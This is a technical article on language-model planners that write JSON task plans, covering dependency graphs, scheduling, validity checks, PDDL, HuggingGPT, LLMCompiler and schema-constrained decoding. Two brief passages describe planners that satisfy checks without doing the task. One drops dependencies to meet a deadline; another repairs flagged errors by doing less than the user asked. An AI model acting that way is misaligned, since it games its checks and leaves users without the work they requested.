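# Machine-readable task plans from language models: dependencies, resource requirements and checking before execution

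## What a machine-readable plan contains and what makes it valid

A machine-readable task plan is a list of steps in a fixed data format, precise enough for a program to carry out without a person interpreting it. Since 2023, researchers have built many systems in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes the plan. Someone types a request in ordinary English, the model breaks it into steps, and conventional software carries them out. Because the whole plan exists before execution starts, the software can run independent steps at the same time and can reject a faulty plan before the mistake has any effect.

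The planner is the component that writes the plan, and the executor, which may be an ordinary program or another model, carries out the steps. A tool is anything the executor can use to do a step, such as a database query, an image-captioning model or a function that sends an email. The planner usually receives a list of available tools and must plan using only those. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) argues for keeping planning, execution and recovery from failures in separate layers, so that a wrong plan can still be identified as one. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments, so it does not demonstrate this benefit.

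### The plan as data

A person asked to write a report on a dataset and a folder of images could work from a numbered list: (1) download the data, (2) download the images, (3) analyse the data, (4) caption the images, (5) write the report. They would know that captioning the images doesn't depend on the dataset, so two people could split the work. A program has only the step numbers, which put captioning after analysis and don't show which steps depend on each other. It can run the steps in order, which is safe but slow, or run them all at once and start the report before the analysis and captions are ready.

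One alternative is to have a language model choose the next step after each step finishes. Wei objects that the dependencies between steps then exist only in the text given to the model. If an agent has to change some code and then run the tests, nothing in the software stops the tests from running first.

The other way is to write the dependencies down. A dependency is a statement that one step cannot start until another has finished, and the usual place to put it is a JSON file. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, sets out the standard, which is short. An object is a set of name/value pairs in curly brackets. An array is an ordered list in square brackets. A value is a string, a number, `true`, `false`, `null`, or another object or array. The report job looks like this:

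```json
{"steps": [
  {"id": "t1", "task": "download data",   "dependencies": [],           "minutes": 10, "gpus": 0},
  {"id": "t2", "task": "download images", "dependencies": [],           "minutes": 5,  "gpus": 0},
  {"id": "t3", "task": "analyse data",    "dependencies": ["t1"],       "minutes": 30, "gpus": 1},
  {"id": "t4", "task": "caption images",  "dependencies": ["t2"],       "minutes": 20, "gpus": 1},
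  {"id": "t5", "task": "write report",    "dependencies": ["t3", "t4"], "minutes": 10, "gpus": 0}
]}
```

Other steps use the `id` to refer to this one. The last two fields are resource requirements, meaning the time, money, equipment or staff that a step needs. A GPU is the type of chip that most AI models run on. Every dependency in this plan is a data dependency, where one step uses another's output, but there are other kinds. For example, a step that deletes the raw data would have to wait for t3 even though it uses nothing that t3 produces.

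JSON borrows its notation from the programming language JavaScript but, as Bray points out, leaves out assignment and invocation. A JSON plan therefore does nothing until an executor reads it, and all the checking takes place after the plan is written and before the executor reads it.

Field names differ from system to system. The planner in *JOVE* (2026), which assigns models to the steps of a plan, must supply an `id`, a `description` and a list of `predecessors`, along with a few fields about output format. *DynAMO* (2026), a system for industrial maintenance, has a `deps` field and adds the name of the software agent responsible for each step and the outputs it will produce. *PlanCompiler* (2026) keeps the steps in one list and the connections between them, as pairs, in another. All three layouts record the same information about order. None has a field for how long a step takes or what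 equipment it ties up, so the example plan contains more information than these planners produce. Without this information, a program can work out which steps must come first but cannot determine whether the job fits into an afternoon.

### From dependencies to an order

A plan can be drawn as a graph, with each step as a point and each dependency as an arrow from the earlier step to the later one. If no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The example has two chains, t1 to t3 and t2 to t4, which meet at t5. A plan with a loop cannot be completed, because each step in the loop indirectly depends on itself.

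A topological sort is an ordering that puts each step after everything it depends on. The example has six, since the two chains can interleave in six ways before t5. In 1962, Arthur Kahn published the standard method for finding one. It counts the outstanding dependencies of each step and puts the steps that have none on a list. It then takes a step off the list, adds it to the end of the order, and subtracts one from the count of each step that was waiting for it. Any step whose count reaches zero joins the list. The method repeats this until the list is empty.

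In the example, the counts of unplaced dependencies for t1 to t5 start at 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. Placing t1 lowers t3's count to 0, and placing t2 does the same for t4. Placing t3 and t4 then lowers t5's count to 0, so t5 goes last and all five steps have a place in the order.

Suppose the planner adds t5 to the dependencies of t1, perhaps on the assumption that the report determines which data to download. The counts become 1, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only t2 can start. Taking t2 frees t4, and taking t4 lowers t5 to 1. The list is then empty, with only two of the five steps placed. Wei's first check on any plan before execution is whether fewer steps come out than went in, which means there is a loop. A plan without loops always passes this check. As lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topological Ordering* note, a graph without loops always has at least one node with no incoming arrow. Removing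 a node cannot create a loop, so the list cannot become empty until every step has been placed.

The steps left over at the end (t1, t3 and t5) only partly identify the error. Here all three are on the loop, but the same three would be left if the loop contained only t1 and t3, because t5 would be stuck behind them. To report the exact error, a validator (a program that tests a plan against fixed rules and lists the violations) has to trace the dependencies among the leftover steps.

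*DynAMO* also has a stricter rule, under which a step may depend only on steps that appear earlier in the file. This rules out loops, but the validator also rejects loop-free plans that list a step before one it depends on.

### From an order to a schedule

The order of the steps alone doesn't determine when each one starts and finishes. Even if the two downloads can run side by side and the `minutes` are right, those times still depend on how many GPUs there are and, with only one, on which step uses it first.

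| Step | One step at a time | Two GPUs | One GPU, images first | One GPU, data first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 download data | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| t2 download images | 10–15 | 0–5 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| t3 analyse data | 15–45 | 10–40 | 25–55 | 10–40 |
| t4 caption images | 45–65 | 5–25 | 5–25 | 40–60 |
| t5 write report | 65–75 | 40–50 | 55–65 | 60–70 |

Running the steps one at a time takes 75 minutes, the sum of their durations. With two GPUs the job takes 50 minutes, and a third GPU would not help, because the length of the critical path sets a lower bound on the finishing time regardless of equipment. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps with the longest total duration. Here it runs through t1, t3 and t5 and takes 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 minutes. The route through the images takes only 35, so captioning could start 15 minutes late without delaying the report. Engineers at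 DuPont and Remington Rand developed this kind of analysis for industrial projects in the late 1950s.

When steps need the same equipment, the critical path is a poor guide to which should run first. With a single GPU, t3 and t4 cannot overlap, even though neither depends on the other. If t4 runs first, it starts at minute 5, t3 starts at minute 25, and the report is ready at minute 65. No schedule can be faster, because the two GPU steps take 50 minutes in total, neither can start before minute 5, and the report takes 10 more minutes once both are done. If t3 runs first because it is on the critical path, the GPU sits idle until minute 10 and the job takes 70 minutes.

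Operations researchers call the general version the resource-constrained project scheduling problem. Cohen, Kress and colleagues (2026), in *Two Communities, One Problem*, state it as follows. Activity $i$ lasts $d_i$ and occupies $r_{ik}$ units of resource $k$, of which $R_k$ exist. The task is to choose start times $S_i$ that satisfy

$$\min S_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_i + d_i \le S_j \ \text{ for each dependency } (i,j), \qquad \sum_{i \in A(t)} r_{ik} \le R_k \ \text{ for all } k \text{ and } t.$$

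$A(t)$ is the set of activities in progress at time $t$, and $n$ is a dummy final activity of zero length, so $S_n$ is the time the project ends. The first constraint enforces the dependencies, and the second keeps the total demand for each resource within its capacity at all times.

Their small example has five activities and one resource with two units. The critical path is 4 time units long, but the activities need 12 units of resource-time in total. With only two resource units available at a time, any schedule takes at least 6 time units, and one that runs the most demanding activity first takes exactly 6.

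Examples this small can be solved by hand. In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method runs in manageable time on every large case. Cohen and colleagues ran two classic exact search methods on 480 benchmark projects under the same time and memory limits. The better one proved its schedule optimal on all 480, and a best-first version of the other did so on 445. A scheduling program should therefore handle a plan of a dozen steps easily, so there is little reason to have a language model guess start times when it could supply durations and let a solver calculate them.

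A GPU is a renewable resource because it is free again when its step ends. A budget is non-renewable, so *Extending Resource Constrained Project Scheduling to Mega-Projects with Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2025) replaces the moment-by-moment limit with a single limit on total use over the whole project. Every schedule in the table uses 50 GPU-minutes. If the budget covers only 40, rescheduling the steps won't make the plan fit, and the planner has to change the steps themselves.

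### Four levels of validity

Papers differ in what they mean by "valid" and "executable". *SPIN* (2026), another industrial planning system, calls a plan executable if it is structurally sound: its fields are consistent, its dependencies point to earlier steps that exist, and its agents exist. The paper notes that this is judged before execution and does not measure success at the task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable only if each action is possible when it comes up, and valid only if the plan also ends at the goal. A plan can be executable in the first sense but not the second, so two papers that report a percentage of "executable" plans may have measured different things.

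It helps to separate four levels, and to break the example once at each.

A plan is *structurally valid* if it parses as JSON, matches its schema (a formal description of the fields and value types the document must have), refers only to steps and tools that exist, and contains no loop. If the dependencies of t5 were changed to `["t3", "t6"]`, the plan would be invalid because there is no t6. Checking the plan against its schema would not catch this error, because a schema can require an array of strings and "t6" is a valid string. Services such as OpenAI's Structured Outputs, which can force a model's text to fit a schema, would not prevent it for the same reason. A further rule must compare each reference with the steps in the plan.

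Whether a plan parses can depend on the software reading it. TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, a parallel standard from the committee behind JavaScript, tells programs not to accept text that breaks the grammar, while Bray allows parsers to accept extensions. One system may therefore reject a plan with a stray comma that another accepts. A repeated field is worse, because Bray warns that the receiving software's behaviour is unpredictable, and many programs keep only the last copy. If a planner writes `dependencies` twice within one step, these programs lose the dependency in the first copy without giving an error message.

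Such a disappearance causes a failure at the next level. A plan is *executable* if every step's inputs and preconditions are available when the step is due to run. If t3's dependency list is emptied, the file still parses, every reference is valid and there is no loop, so the plan would pass *DynAMO*'s checks. The paper describes these checks as turning plan validity into a "pre-execution guarantee", but the guarantee covers only structure. An executor with a free GPU will start the analysis at minute 0, ten minutes before the data arrive.

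This sort of fault can stay hidden for a long time. An executor that runs one step at a time, in file order, will download the data first anyway, so the plan breaks only when somebody switches on parallel execution. Or an old copy of the dataset may be on the disk, in which case the analysis uses it and produces a normal-looking report. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues make a related complaint about judging agents by results alone, since a run can reach its goal after an illegal step.

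*Feasible* means that the plan can be carried out within its limits on time, money and capacity. If the missing dependency is restored, only one GPU is available and the deadline is 60 minutes, the plan is infeasible because the best schedule takes 65 minutes, although no individual step is wrong. Cohen and colleagues call a schedule feasible if it respects the dependencies and never exceeds capacity. A plan without start times is feasible if at least one schedule meets all its limits. Without a deadline or budget, any loop-free plan whose steps each fit the available equipment is feasible, because the steps can run one at a time. Deadlines make the check difficult, because showing that a plan cannot meet one means ruling out every possible schedule. The result also depends on how accurate the estimates are. If the analysis takes 45 minutes instead of 30, the two-GPU schedule finishes at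 minute 65 instead of minute 50.

The order of the checks matters because a plan with missing dependencies can meet a deadline that the correct plan misses. If a scheduler with one GPU receives the faulty plan in which t3 has no dependencies, it starts the analysis at minute 0 and the captioning at minute 30, and finishes the report at minute 60, exactly on the deadline, even though the plan cannot work. Removing a constraint can never make the best schedule longer, so a planner required to meet a deadline could make its plan look better by leaving out dependencies.

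Last, a plan is *goal-reaching* if carrying it out produces what the user wanted. Suppose the user asked for a report comparing this year's data with last year's, but t1 downloads only this year's. The plan is structurally valid, every input arrives on time, and with two GPUs it finishes in 50 minutes, but it is not goal-reaching because the report lacks last year's data.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), which uses language models to plan the movements of physical machines, gives a less artificial case. The user asked for two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel, and the models first planned it that way. After the control software reported a possible collision, they sometimes made one truck wait for the other. The new plan ran safely and the software reported no further failures, but the trucks no longer drove in parallel, so the researchers counted these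 cases as failures. The repair itself caused the problem. The usual way to fix a rejected plan is to return the detected errors to the planner, but a planner that receives only the errors can easily eliminate them by doing less than the user wanted.

At each level, the validator needs more information than at the one before. It can check structure with only the plan, its schema and a list of tools. To check executability, it also needs to know what each step actually consumes and produces, which the planner may have recorded incorrectly in the `dependencies` field. Checking feasibility also requires resource capacities and estimates. Testing the goal requires a written definition of success that a program can compare with the outcome.

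### Preconditions, effects and PDDL

Researchers in automated planning had a way of writing down that missing information decades before language models. They describe an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its effects, the facts it makes true or false. A symbolic planner is a search program that takes such descriptions, a starting state and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions leading from one to the other. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues created for a planning competition in 1998. Its first manual, *PDDL* (1998), gives the purpose of the language as expressing the "physics" of a domain. In PDDL, step t3 would look roughly like this:

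```
(:action analyse-data
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (have-data)
  :effect (have-results))
```

In PDDL, the dependency follows from the actions' preconditions and effects, not from a dependency field. The analysis needs `have-data`, and only the download makes it true. In a JSON plan, the planner just states that t3 needs t1. Because someone has written the reason into the PDDL description, a program can use it to catch the error that passed every structural check. The program begins from the starting state, tries the analysis first, finds `have-data` false, and stops.

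Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define this formally. Let $s_0$ be the starting state, and let $\gamma(s,a)$ be the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, which is undefined if $a$ is impossible there. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is executable if every $s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$ is defined, and valid if it is executable and $s_T$ is a goal state. Their test harness gives each failed attempt at a solvable task exactly one label. For plans that a model writes out in full, the labels are malformed output, a violated precondition, a goal not reached, and a false claim that no plan exists. The first three correspond fairly closely to failures of structure, executability and goal. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) similarly distinguishes a success rate, for plans that obey the rules and reach the goal, from an executability rate, for plans that obey the rules whether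 or not they reach the goal. It criticizes both scores as all-or-nothing, since a plan with one bad action counts the same as gibberish. Benchmarks such as PlanBench also rely on simulating a plan's actions. The language gained limits on time and quantities, which feasibility depends on, for the 2002 competition.

Whether a plan passes this kind of checker depends on the description the checker uses. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) illustrates the notation with three blocks on a table, the goal of having block a on block b, and a one-action plan, `stack(a, b)`. The same plan would fail on its first precondition in the common textbook version of the blocks world, where a robot hand has to be holding a block before it can stack it.

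Debnath and colleagues also gradually replaced the names of the facts in a blocks problem with other symbols, leaving everything else unchanged, including the shortest solution. Such a change does not affect a symbolic planner, but the language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced, apparently because it had been relying on what the names mean. The model never declined to answer, and the extra failures were malformed and impossible actions.

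For a request like the report on data and images, that reliance is also the model's main advantage. Nobody has written a formal description of what "caption images" or "write report" requires and changes, and it's hard to see what fact in PDDL would distinguish a report that compares two years from one that doesn't. A language model can still plan the job from the words. Without such a description, a validator can check the plan's structure, and its feasibility if somebody supplies the estimates, but it can't check the planner's account of what each step needs.

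## HuggingGPT and LLMCompiler: running a plan from its dependency fields

HuggingGPT and LLMCompiler, both from 2023, run plans using dependencies that a language model has stated and nothing has checked. HuggingGPT, from Zhejiang University and Microsoft Research Asia, coordinates AI models that handle text, images, sound and video. LLMCompiler, from a group at UC Berkeley, speeds up more ordinary tool calls such as web searches. In both, the language model lists the steps and which outputs each one uses, and a simple program works out from this list what can run and when. Newer systems still work this way.

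### HuggingGPT's four stages

In early 2023, ChatGPT handled only text. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had models for captioning photos, detecting objects, generating speech and many other tasks. Most of them had a written description. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to choose among these models and combine them.

In the first stage, task planning, ChatGPT receives a prompt containing an output template, a list of 24 supported task types, a few worked examples and the chat history, and returns a plan as a JSON list. In the second, model selection, the program finds models of the right type for each step, ranks them by downloads and shows the top few to ChatGPT, which picks one. In the third, the program runs the chosen models, locally if it has a copy and on Hugging Face's servers otherwise. Finally, ChatGPT receives the plan, the chosen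 models and their outputs, and writes a reply to the user.

Each step in the plan has four fields:

- `task` is the type of task, such as `image-to-text`.
- `id` is the step's number.
- `dep` lists the steps that must finish first. A step that needs none has `[-1]`, so a validator that checks whether every reference exists has to make an exception for -1.
- `args` holds the inputs, which can be text, an image, audio or video.

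ChatGPT writes the plan before any step has run, so it can't fill in `args` with the name of a file that an earlier step will produce. It writes a placeholder such as `<resource>-0`, which stands for the output of step 0. Once step 0 finishes, the program replaces the placeholder with the file or text it produced. Steps with no unfinished dependencies run in parallel.

Shen and colleagues asked for JSON in the prompt and made characters such as curly brackets slightly more likely, but neither step guarantees the format. They list the model's failures to follow instructions as a limitation because such failures can crash the program.

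### From a request to a picture

One of the worked examples in the planning prompt turns a photo into a new picture of a girl reading a book. With `id` moved to the front, its plan is:

```json
[
  {"id": 0, "task": "pose-detection", "dep": [-1],
   "args": {"image": "e3.jpg"}},
  {"id": 1, "task": "pose-text-to-image", "dep": [0],
   "args": {"image": "<resource>-0", "text": "a girl reading a book"}}
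]
```

Step 0 can start at once. A pose-detection model takes the photo and produces an image of the person's posture, which the program saves. Step 1, which depends on that image, can then start. The program replaces the placeholder with the saved image, and an image generator draws a girl reading in the same posture. ChatGPT then generates a reply with the picture's location and the models used to make it. In a longer case, where the user also wanted a spoken description, the plan had six steps, with object detection, image classification, captioning and speech added.

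In the example that ChatGPT is supposed to copy, the request printed beside the two-step plan refers to an HED image, which is a drawing of the edges in a photo. The plan is structurally valid and would run, but its first step makes an image of posture instead.

The plan also records the same dependency twice, in `dep` and in the placeholder, and the two can conflict. If step 1 had `[-1]` in `dep`, the program would launch it immediately, with no image to substitute for the placeholder. A validator could catch this by comparing the two fields. It would also need to check the placeholder's exact spelling. In another published case, where the user wanted an invoice read aloud, ChatGPT wrote `<resource-0>` instead of `<resource>-0`. A program that replaced only the prescribed string would send the speech model the placeholder instead of the invoice text.

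### How good the plans were

Shen and colleagues collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write the reference plans, because labelling them by hand was too much work. GPT-3.5 chose the reference task for 52.62% of the one-step requests. This score is hard to interpret, since a plan that differs from GPT-4's may still be right. GPT-4's own answers also seem inconsistent. In an experiment on the choice of worked examples, it scored at most 67.52% on one-step requests, even though it had written all the labels for them.

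Experts wrote reference plans for 46 complex requests, 24 of them sequential (a simple chain of steps) and 22 graph-shaped (with branches). GPT-4's accuracy was 41.36% on the sequential requests and 58.33% on the graph ones, while GPT-3.5's was 18.18% and 20.83%, respectively.

Branching plans are probably not easier than chains, and 46 requests are too few to show that they are. Treating each score as a share of 24 requests gives 95% intervals of roughly 25–61% and 39–76%, which overlap heavily. The request counts may also be wrong, because 58.33% is 14 out of 24 but doesn't match any whole number out of 22. Shen and colleagues also say that GPT-4 judged accuracy on graph requests, so it may have graded its own plans.

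A bigger limitation is that these tests score only the type of each task and ignore its inputs. They would miss an error in one of the paper's showcase conversations. The user has HuggingGPT turn a photo into an edge image, then asks for a picture of a zoo based on the edge image. The second plan has the right task type, but its input is the original photo, not the edge image. *TaskBench*, a later benchmark from the same group, also scores the dependencies.

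Three human experts evaluated the whole system on 130 requests. They assessed whether each plan could run, whether it made sense for the request, and whether the final result satisfied the user.

| Judgement | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13b | Alpaca-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan can run | 91.22% | 79.41% | 51.04% |
| Plan suits the request | 78.47% | 58.41% | 32.17% |
| Request resolved | 63.08% | 15.64% | 6.92% |

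A high rate of executable plans is weak evidence that a system works. With GPT-3.5, 91.22% of plans passed, which roughly measures executability, but only 63.08% of requests (82 of 130) were resolved, which roughly measures reaching the goal. Sampling error on the second figure is about 8 points either way, too small to explain the 28-point gap. Some of the loss happens in planning, where about 13% of plans could run but didn't suit the request. The rest must come from poor choices of model, mistakes by the models themselves and bad final answers, but the paper doesn't trace individual requests through the stages to show how much each contributes. The gap is much wider for Vicuna-13b, a small open model, with which about four in five plans could run but fewer than one in six requests were resolved.

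Even the 63% figure may be too high, because the experimenters built each request from three to five task types on Hugging Face's list. The system therefore always had suitable tools.

### LLMCompiler

HuggingGPT can run steps in parallel, but Shen and colleagues did not measure how much time this saves. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) reports the time saved by running steps in parallel, based on experiments from late 2023. These compared LLMCompiler with ReAct, the standard method for having a model choose each step after seeing the previous step's result.

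Suppose a user asks how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's. LLMCompiler's planner would write something like this:

```
1. search("Microsoft market cap")
2. search("Apple market cap")
3. math("$2 / $1")
4. finish()
```

This plan is a list of function calls, not JSON, and it has no dependency field. The placeholders `$1` and `$2` pass outputs between steps and also mark dependencies, because a step that uses the output of step 1 has to wait for it. The planner's prompt requires step numbers to increase and allows a step to use only the outputs of earlier steps. A plan that follows these rules cannot contain a loop, for the same reason as in *DynAMO*.

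The task-fetching unit is an ordinary program, named after the part of a processor that fetches instructions. It sends steps 1 and 2 to the executor immediately. When both results are back, it substitutes the two market values into step 3 and sends that step. The executor runs all the steps it receives in parallel, since the task-fetching unit has already resolved their dependencies. A language model then reads the results and either answers the user or requests another plan from the planner, whereas HuggingGPT plans only once.

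Tools would otherwise have to wait while the planner writes a long plan, so LLMCompiler streams the plan. The first search can start while the planner is still writing step 3. On questions that combine searches with slow calculations, streaming cut the average time from 21.72 to 16.69 seconds. When the tools were only quick searches, it saved 1–3%.

Streaming conflicts with checking a plan before execution. Because steps can refer only to earlier steps, a validator can check each one as it arrives and reject an unknown tool or a reference to a missing step. But it cannot check whether the plan fits a budget, or whether a later step is malformed, until some of the earlier steps have run. This is a problem if the first step sends an email, but it hardly matters if the early steps are web searches.

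### Speed, cost and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used three main sets of questions. HotpotQA questions compare two things and need two independent searches, while the film questions need eight. ParallelQA, which they created, has 113 questions in which calculations depend on search results. In the table, ReAct comes first in each pair.

| Questions | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Speedup | Cost per 1,000 questions |
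|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.47% / 62.00% | 7.12 / 3.95 | 1.80× | $5.00 / $1.47 |
| Films | 72.47% / 77.13% | 20.47 / 5.47 | 3.74× | $20.46 / $3.04 |
| ParallelQA | 89.09% / 89.38% | 35.90 / 16.69 | 2.15× | $480 / $103 |

LLMCompiler costs less because it mostly needs one call to plan and one to answer, while ReAct sends the growing record of its work back to the model at every step. Accuracy is about the same on two of the three sets. On the film questions, ReAct with its original prompt answered before looking up all eight films about 85% of the time. Extra instructions only partly fixed this. The table's accuracy and time figures for HotpotQA and the films include those instructions. LLMCompiler completed all eight searches 99% of the time, since they were already in the plan. ReAct's flexibility occasionally helped. It could try another spelling of a name when a search failed,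 and it was more accurate than LLMCompiler on the few HotpotQA questions where it made exactly one extra search.

Eight parallel searches made the film questions only 3.74 times faster, and Kim and colleagues give a simple model of why. Take $N$ independent steps. Let $e_i$ be the time step $i$ takes to run, $p_i$ the time ReAct spends deciding on it, and $q_i$ the time the planner spends writing it. Without streaming, the speedup is

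$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i + e_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i + \max_i e_i}.$$

This approaches $N$ when the tools are slow and take equally long, and is close to 1 when planning takes nearly all the time. On the film questions, planning took 1.88 seconds and writing the answer took 1.62, together well over half the total. The slowest search took almost twice as long as the average one, and the answer couldn't be written until it finished.

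LLMCompiler can be slower than ReAct. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler with GPT-3.5 found a suitable product 48.2% of the time, compared with 19.8% for ReAct, but took 10.48 seconds instead of 5.98. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra time mainly to the planner's overhead. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, repeats this explanation. But LLMCompiler also did more work, because it opened every product a search returned, while ReAct tended to settle on one early.

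Kim and colleagues traced only three of 36 wrong answers on ParallelQA to the planner. They describe a kind of planner error in which a step refers to the wrong earlier step, so the plan is structurally valid but uses the wrong data. However, the questions were easy to plan for, because they involved two tools and a handful of dependency patterns, and the prompt included five worked examples.

The advantage can disappear on less tidy tasks. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted LLMCompiler on four benchmarks with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. It scored 1.9 points above a plain step-by-step agent on one benchmark and 7.2 to 16.7 points below it on the other three, which included multi-turn conversations and customer-service tasks. The researchers did not measure time, and they concede that a different adaptation might do better.

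### The format in later systems

Lu, Liu and Dong (2025), in *OrchDAG*, credit LLMCompiler for the idea of planning tool calls as a graph. Their dataset of artificial tool-use problems writes each step roughly like this:

```
{task_id: task_4, toolname: compare_prices,
 payload: {currency: "EUR", first: $2.price, second: $3.cost},
 dependencies: [task_2, task_3]}
```

The fields correspond almost one for one to HuggingGPT's `id`, `task`, `args` and `dep`, and the dollar signs are LLMCompiler's. The part after the dot in `$2.price` is new. A tool often returns a JSON object with several fields, and this part picks out one of them. A program can therefore also check that `price` is in the list of fields that tool 2 returns. Lu and colleagues run this kind of check when generating their data.

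It also gives the planner more chances to make mistakes, especially because the dataset deliberately gives an output and the input it feeds different names. GPT-4o produced the whole graph correctly for 18% of test problems with no worked examples and 24% with three. Claude 4 scored 15% and 22%. Both models are newer than GPT-4 Turbo, which made only three planning errors on ParallelQA, so their worse results here are probably due mainly to harder problems.

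*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes an agent system that separates the order of steps (`depends_on`) from the flow of data (`param_refs`). If a step takes data from another, the program automatically adds the other step to its `depends_on`, so the mismatch that can occur in a HuggingGPT plan cannot arise. Like LLMCompiler, KAIJU is slower than ReAct on simple requests because it spends time planning.

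*ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for recovering from tool errors, runs its graphs in layers, finishing every step in one layer before starting the next. This is simpler than LLMCompiler's method but can waste time. In the data-and-images job, captioning would start at minute 10, after an unrelated download finishes, instead of at minute 5.

### Missing and unnecessary dependencies

Placeholders make it hard to leave out a data dependency by accident, since the step would then lack an input. They don't help when two steps affect each other without passing anything through the plan, for example by changing the same file. Lu and colleagues say their format does not yet cover file operations.

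*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens then, using the task of removing an outdated option from Django, a widely used web framework. One AI agent changes the central definition, and three others then update the code that uses it, in parallel. Two of the three also edit the same test file, so one can silently overwrite the other's work even though the plan looks sound. One of them also relies on a value that the first agent has deleted. It runs after the first agent, as planned, but its code still fails because a dependency guarantees only that the earlier step has finished.

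Running this plan in parallel took about 40% less time than running the steps one by one, but the result was wrong. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan worked and took about 19% less time than the sequential one (a 1.23x speedup). So around half of the time originally saved came from starting steps before the ones they depended on had finished. These figures are averages over five runs of a single task with a human-written plan, and the proportion will differ elsewhere.

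A missing dependency can leave agents stuck in a cycle instead of producing an error or a wrong answer. In a case from *When to Use Subagents* (2026), agents had to build the game Doom for an unusual processor. The plan left out the build settings' dependence on the simulated machine's memory layout. The build agent kept adjusting irrelevant settings while the test agent kept asking for new builds, and neither could get out of the cycle.

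An unnecessary dependency doesn't change the result, but it can slow the job. Wei points out that software may detect a missing dependency at run time, when a step receives incomplete input, but can't detect an extra one, because the plan is structurally valid and everything works. In the data-and-images job with two GPUs, making the image download wait for the data download doesn't delay the report, because the image branch has 15 minutes to spare. Making captioning wait for the analysis delays the report from minute 50 to minute 70.

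A planner that is unsure whether one step needs another should therefore usually add the dependency. At worst, the steps run one after another and the job takes 75 minutes. The exception is a job with a deadline. If the report is due at minute 60, the unnecessary wait for the analysis makes a feasible plan infeasible, and a scheduler will reject it without identifying the dependency as the cause.

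## Structured Outputs: forcing a plan to match a JSON schema

Shen and colleagues asked for JSON in HuggingGPT's prompt, but a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will produce it. In August 2024, OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, which forces the model's text to match a schema supplied by the developer. This removes most formatting errors, though a plan that matches its schema can still have a loop in its dependencies.

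### Asking, retrying and constraining

The simplest way to get JSON is to describe the format in the prompt. For more certainty, a program can check each reply against the schema and ask again if it doesn't match. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, a post about .txt, a company that sells an alternative, objects that retrying is slow, multiplies the cost and may never succeed. The number of retries depends on the model. If attempts were independent, a model that followed the schema 40% of the time would need an average of 2.5 calls per plan, and one that followed it 93% of the time would need 1.08. In practice, a model that fails to follow a schema once will probably fail on it again.

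Constrained decoding instead prevents the error while the model is writing. OpenAI had already offered a weaker feature, JSON mode, which produces valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema, so a plan could still lack a `dependencies` field.

Here is a schema for the five-step data-and-images plan:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"steps": {"type": "array", "items": {
   "type": "object",
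   "properties": {
     "id": {"type": "string"},
     "task": {"type": "string"},
     "dependencies": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
     "minutes": {"type": "integer"},
     "gpus": {"type": "integer"}},
   "required": ["id", "task", "dependencies", "minutes", "gpus"],
   "additionalProperties": false}}},
 "required": ["steps"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or some punctuation. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains what changes:

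1. Before the model starts, the software converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are legal and can describe nesting to any depth.
2. At each position, it works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and picks from the rest.

Suppose the plan so far ends in `"minutes": `, and the model gives probability 0.5 to `30`, 0.2 to `45` and 0.3 to a quotation mark, which would begin something like "half an hour". The schema requires an integer, so the quotation mark drops to zero and the other two rise to 0.71 and 0.29. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, with the prompt left out,

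$$P_C(s_t \mid s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t},$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, $V_C$ is the set of legal next tokens and $Z_t$ is their total probability, here 0.7.

At launch, the first request with a new schema usually took up to 10 seconds longer, or up to a minute longer for a complex schema, while OpenAI's servers built the grammar. Later requests reused it. The model could still refuse an unsafe request, and a reply that hit the length limit was cut off, leaving the plan incomplete. An executor that starts steps while the plan is still arriving, as LLMCompiler's does, might already have run some of them before the cutoff.

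OpenAI tested Structured Outputs on its own set of complex schemas. The older gpt-4-0613 matched them less than 40% of the time. The new gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained on complicated schemas, reached 93% without constraints and 100% with them.

### What the providers offer in 2026

Schema enforcement is now a standard feature. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide recommends it over JSON mode whenever possible. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* page described a public beta for two models in November 2025. By October 2026, Anthropic had made the feature generally available and listed 17 supported models. Anthropic's feature also uses constrained decoding. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers schema enforcement for Claude and for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

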